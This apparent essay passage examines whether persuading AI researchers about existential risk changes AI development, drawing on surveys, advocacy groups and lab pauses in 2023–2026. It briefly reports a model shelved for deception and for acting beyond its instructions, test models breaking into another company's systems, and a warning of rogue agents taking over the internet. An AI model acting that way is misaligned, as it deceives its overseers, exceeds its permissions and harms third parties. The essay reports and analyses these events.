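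Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. It had asked for a further $200,000, which, with its remaining funds, would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. Several funders said it was close to meeting their standard. Most gave little or no explanation, and Arkose guessed that they feared a bad call would put a senior researcher off the subject. The closure therefore doesn't show that the calls failed, but the donors most interested in this kind of work had concluded that their money would do more good elsewhere.

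### Hinton, Bengio and the effect of ChatGPT

The two best-known changes of mind came in 2023, and neither followed a campaign of this kind. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He said at the time that he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. He reached this argument from his own technical work and from what the new models could do.

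Yoshua Bengio also attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT, which made him think human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. That year he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Both men had signed the 2015 open letter, so they had known of the concern for at least eight years. Hendrycks, a more extreme case, raised his probability of catastrophe from 20 per cent in 2021 to 80 per cent in 2023, according to a list of estimates reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He knew the arguments long before 2021, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind because someone explained them to him. Russell's change of mind also followed signs of progress towards AGI.

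Yann LeCun complicates this explanation. He signed the same letter and watched the same progress, yet Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites him as putting the risk at effectively zero. LeCun has long argued that large language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. If Gates was right that belief in AGI comes first, ChatGPT could have changed Bengio's mind but not LeCun's because they disagreed about whether it was a step toward AGI.

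### What the surveys show

A few famous people may not represent the field, so surveys are a useful check. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and ChatGPT had appeared between the two. That date had shifted by only about a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

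ChatGPT seems to have changed typical researchers' expectations about dates far more than their expectations about extinction. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median probability of human extinction or something similar had been at least 5 per cent in every round since 2016, and that most versions of the question still gave exactly 5 per cent in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a mean of 16.2 per cent for one version, so a minority must have given much higher figures. A median can also stay the same while individual answers change, especially when people favour round numbers like 5 and 10.

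Thomas Dietterich, who had joined Russell in the 2015 letter to AI Magazine, read the survey's questions and refused to answer them. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk, that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, and that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent. These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers inflated the result, though 85 per cent of those invited never took part. They don't fully answer Dietterich's objection to how the questions frame the subject.

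The evidence is weak for a popular explanation of scepticism, that sceptics haven't met the arguments. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in ML, most of them academics, and found that only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence", the usual technical term for the idea behind instrumental incentives, well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation, −0.23, accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's sample also included safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship he belonged to, who would probably be both well read and concerned.

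Field also ran the closest thing to a controlled trial of persuasion, randomly assigning participants one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no reading had a statistically significant effect on their views. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is also a much weaker test of persuasion than an hour with Gates. Still, the result suggests researchers can find an argument plausible without moving towards its conclusion.

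Many researchers already agreed in general terms that AI's risks deserved attention. In Field's survey, 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also thought such risks were overstated. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70 per cent of researchers wanted work on reducing AI's risks to have higher priority, according to *A survey of 2778 researchers* on the news site The Decoder. The Decoder also reported that about 35 per cent wanted slower progress, about 35 per cent wanted faster progress, and 27 per cent were content with the current pace.

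By November 2026 that balance seemed to have shifted. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Some of the rise could be due to differences in the questions and in who answered them. In July, Hsiao (2026) had reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies wanted an international framework capable of slowing development. The signatories chose to sign, so their number can't show what their colleagues think, but their request went much further than the 2015 letter.

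Researchers can want to slow down without accepting Russell's argument. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Most of these would be serious even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

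For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to transform the world more than any previous technological revolution, because it will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Researchers more broadly were slower to accept that current methods would lead to AGI. Only 27 per cent of Field's earlier sample thought existing methods could produce it, and in a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to do so.

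On this evidence, visible progress did more than argument to change minds, mainly by making AGI seem near enough to worry about. The arguments may still have mattered, because people who had heard them had a reason to see a better chatbot as a warning as well as an achievement. If so, a conversation that seemed to fail could still have an effect years later. Gates's interviewees would be a good group to test this on, because their views were recorded before ChatGPT came out, with the follow-up taking place four months before its release. Authors from the same conferences whom Gates never interviewed could serve as a comparison.

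## Whether persuaded researchers can change what gets built

By autumn 2026, many researchers wanted AI to develop more slowly. Their view helps only as far as they can act on it, and several groups who share their worry think other people are in a better position to act.

### The case for other audiences

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent most of its first 24 years on technical research into making very capable AI safe. At the end of 2024, it wrote that this research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, so its *2024 Communications Strategy* names policymakers and their staff as its main audience. MIRI expects the usual legislative bargaining to weaken any law unless legislators understand that misaligned superhuman systems would kill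 everyone, including their own children. Unlike Hendrycks, who left extinction out of a paper meant for academics, MIRI refuses to soften its message for any audience.

MIRI would like to convince AI experts, but it doesn't expect to win over a large majority of them and doesn't think it has to. It still seeks out very technical people, because they are its most committed advocates and only they can test its arguments properly.

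ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, takes the case to legislators. "The bottleneck right now is lack of awareness," it writes, and it finds that each politician who signs up makes the next one easier to approach. Its *2025 Impact report* lists more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and two debates in the House of Lords. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the group's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and rated further funding as probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. But getting a briefing is much easier than getting a law passed. The analysis also credits ControlAI with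 a cross-party amendment to a government bill, though an amendment has no legal force unless Parliament passes it.

Elected politicians want to please voters, so MIRI seeks public support too, though it leaves protests and local organising to others. Humans in Control, which Gates founded in January 2026, does that work in the United States. It considers political will the main thing missing, and trains volunteers to question candidates before the 2028 presidential primaries. It hopes the winner of the election will act in early 2029. It acknowledges that it might fail because people care about present harms but won't organise around loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests why. It reports that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. A campaign built on that anger could lower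 electricity bills without producing any safety rules.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A chief executive like him can order any of this without waiting for a legislature. But Amodei doesn't think goodwill is enough, and he proposes laws that would require audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

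Someone who puts researchers first can reply that the other audiences depend on researchers. MIRI admits that some policymakers can't check its claims and will turn to advisers. Amodei was a researcher, and was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he ran a company. This is a good reason to persuade some researchers, but a few respected ones may be enough to advise a government, and nobody can tell which doctoral student will found a company.

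### Power inside the companies

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, shows safety work changing a product. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, objected to the model's deception and its willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI could not have known about these behaviors unless researchers had built tests for them. But Jain's explanation doesn't show that her team could have stopped the release against management's wishes. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* notes that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

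Anthropic announced a delay of its own that month. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough, and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for a deal with China. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic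 was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is closer to what Hendrycks had wanted.

Staff had been pressing the companies for years before these decisions. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking for the freedom to criticise their companies in public.

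The July 2026 letter had far more support. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had officially endorsed it. But rather than ask the signatories' employers to slow down, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of doing so, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If a chief executive and several chief scientists feel unable to act without the government, their junior colleagues can hardly expect to do better.

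Endorsing the letter committed the companies to very little. In August, OpenAI paused some work on models because of Astra's skill at hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes the companies' pauses as partly a response to mounting concern, but the break-in would have been reason enough. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

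Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 7 September. A hundred million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown the same week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and both promised outside evaluators more access. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, cautions that Amodei was not necessarily replying to Coxon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the speed of progress since the summer as one reason for the slowdown. If the resignation had an effect,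 it probably came through the public and Congress, whose anger Berkowitz also describes.

Coxon's account of Anthropic is awkward for anyone who puts researchers first, because by his account the staff were already persuaded and the company was still one of the leaders of the race. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well and were still "locked in a race to get there first". Samuel Marks, the other colleague who backed him, said that concern rises with seniority and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

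Amodei is more hopeful about what researchers can do. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. His account flatters his company, but the mechanism is plausible because labs compete hard for the same people. Researchers have this influence mainly when they are choosing a job, and leaving one can be expensive. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios interview. Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares at a value that might approach $2 trillion.

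Employees have much more power when nearly all of them act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. No group of researchers has yet used this kind of pressure to force a lab to stop training a model.

### Concern as a reason to build

People who are warned that AI will be powerful enough to end the world also hear that it will be powerful. Some may try to build it first, believing they will be more careful than whoever would otherwise build it.

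Amodei's account of founding Anthropic fits part of this description. He entered the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medicine, not because of a warning about its risks. He soon became worried about those risks and asked himself whether he should work on AI at all. He decided that the danger depended on how people built it, and that a careful company could pull the rest of the industry towards better practices. His concern, which might have led him to stop, became a reason to build AI. He admits that a company has more influence when it leads and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

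Whether such a company reduces the danger depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose a careless lab, working alone, has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful lab with a 10 per cent chance joins in, and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the competition leaves both labs less time for safety and adds five points to each figure, the risk returns to 20 per cent, and a larger increase would push it higher. Amodei believes that Anthropic has lowered the risk overall, but nobody can observe what would have happened if he hadn't founded it.

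Katja Grace, who led the surveys of researchers, argued in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had given too little attention to slowing it down. She also argued that winning a race to build it is not worth much if the winner's own system is likely to destroy everyone. The racing argument is strongest against those who put the risk very high, because someone who thinks a careful lab would probably succeed can accept it and still want to be first.

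Those who put researchers first may need to consider which message to send. The rule against capabilities externalities covers which projects safety researchers should avoid, but not whether a worried and talented person should join a frontier lab. Coxon addressed that choice, and urged lab researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

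### How many people safety research needs

When Hendrycks asked for thousands of safety researchers in 2021, people did nearly all the research. By July 2026 the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier*. Shantanu Jain, a signatory who works at OpenAI, said AI was already performing superhuman feats of software engineering and speeding up scientific research.

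AI agents will probably first take over research whose results are easy to check. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to turn safety into problems of this kind, so the problems they designed for a large field may be the ones where human researchers are needed least. Choosing which problems matter is probably harder to automate, because no score measures whether the choice was right.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, 80 for running experiments and 20 for choosing the question and judging the results. If AI agents take over the experiments, 200 people can do what used to take 1,000. But if agents also speed up capabilities research fivefold, safety research still needs all 1,000 people to keep up. Either way, the work left for people requires experience, which newly recruited students lack.

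According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. Lifland doubts that this will produce a reliable way to align superintelligence within a year or two. If he is right, the field still needs many people who can tell whether a convincing result is sound. But automation could weaken the bargaining power that Amodei describes, because a lab that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear losing them.

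### Whether norms can change in time

Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to recruit students who would later become professors with students of their own, which takes a decade or more. More than eleven years passed between Russell's open letter and OpenAI's decision to scrap a deceptive model. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On that timetable, someone who starts a doctorate now will finish too late to influence what gets built.

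Norms sometimes change quickly, however. In July 2026 lab employees asked for the option of slowing down, and by the middle of September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace. Years of argument may have made that possible by teaching people inside the labs what the warning signs would mean. But the change was mostly in what people said, and the delays that followed lasted weeks.

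Working through other audiences may not be faster. Humans in Control is working towards presidential action in 2029, and MIRI wants an agreement between major powers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require international coordination. If so, even a complete change of norms among researchers in American labs would not be enough. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to reach leading researchers in China as well, but a shared norm is hard to verify across borders, and governments would probably want inspections.

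### What the advocates did next

Gates left Arkose before it closed, but still supported its mission. Gates wrote that someone as skilled as the new director had been hard to find, and that it was a relief to have her leading the outreach to ML researchers. Gates then founded Humans in Control because grassroots advocacy seemed an important gap. In August 2026 Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate campaign 350.org and had far more organising experience than Gates, took over as executive director. Gates stayed on to support the group while looking for a more suitable role. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of frontier labs, but not from the labs' founders or top executives.

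Hendrycks later addressed a wider audience. In May 2023 his Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses governments. It proposes that states deter one another from trying to seize control of AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Woodside moved into policy and co-founded the Secure AI Project, which works on laws for AI developers.

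Russell objected to regulating basic research and later called for governments to certify models before release. The two positions are compatible because a government can test a finished model without telling scientists what to study.
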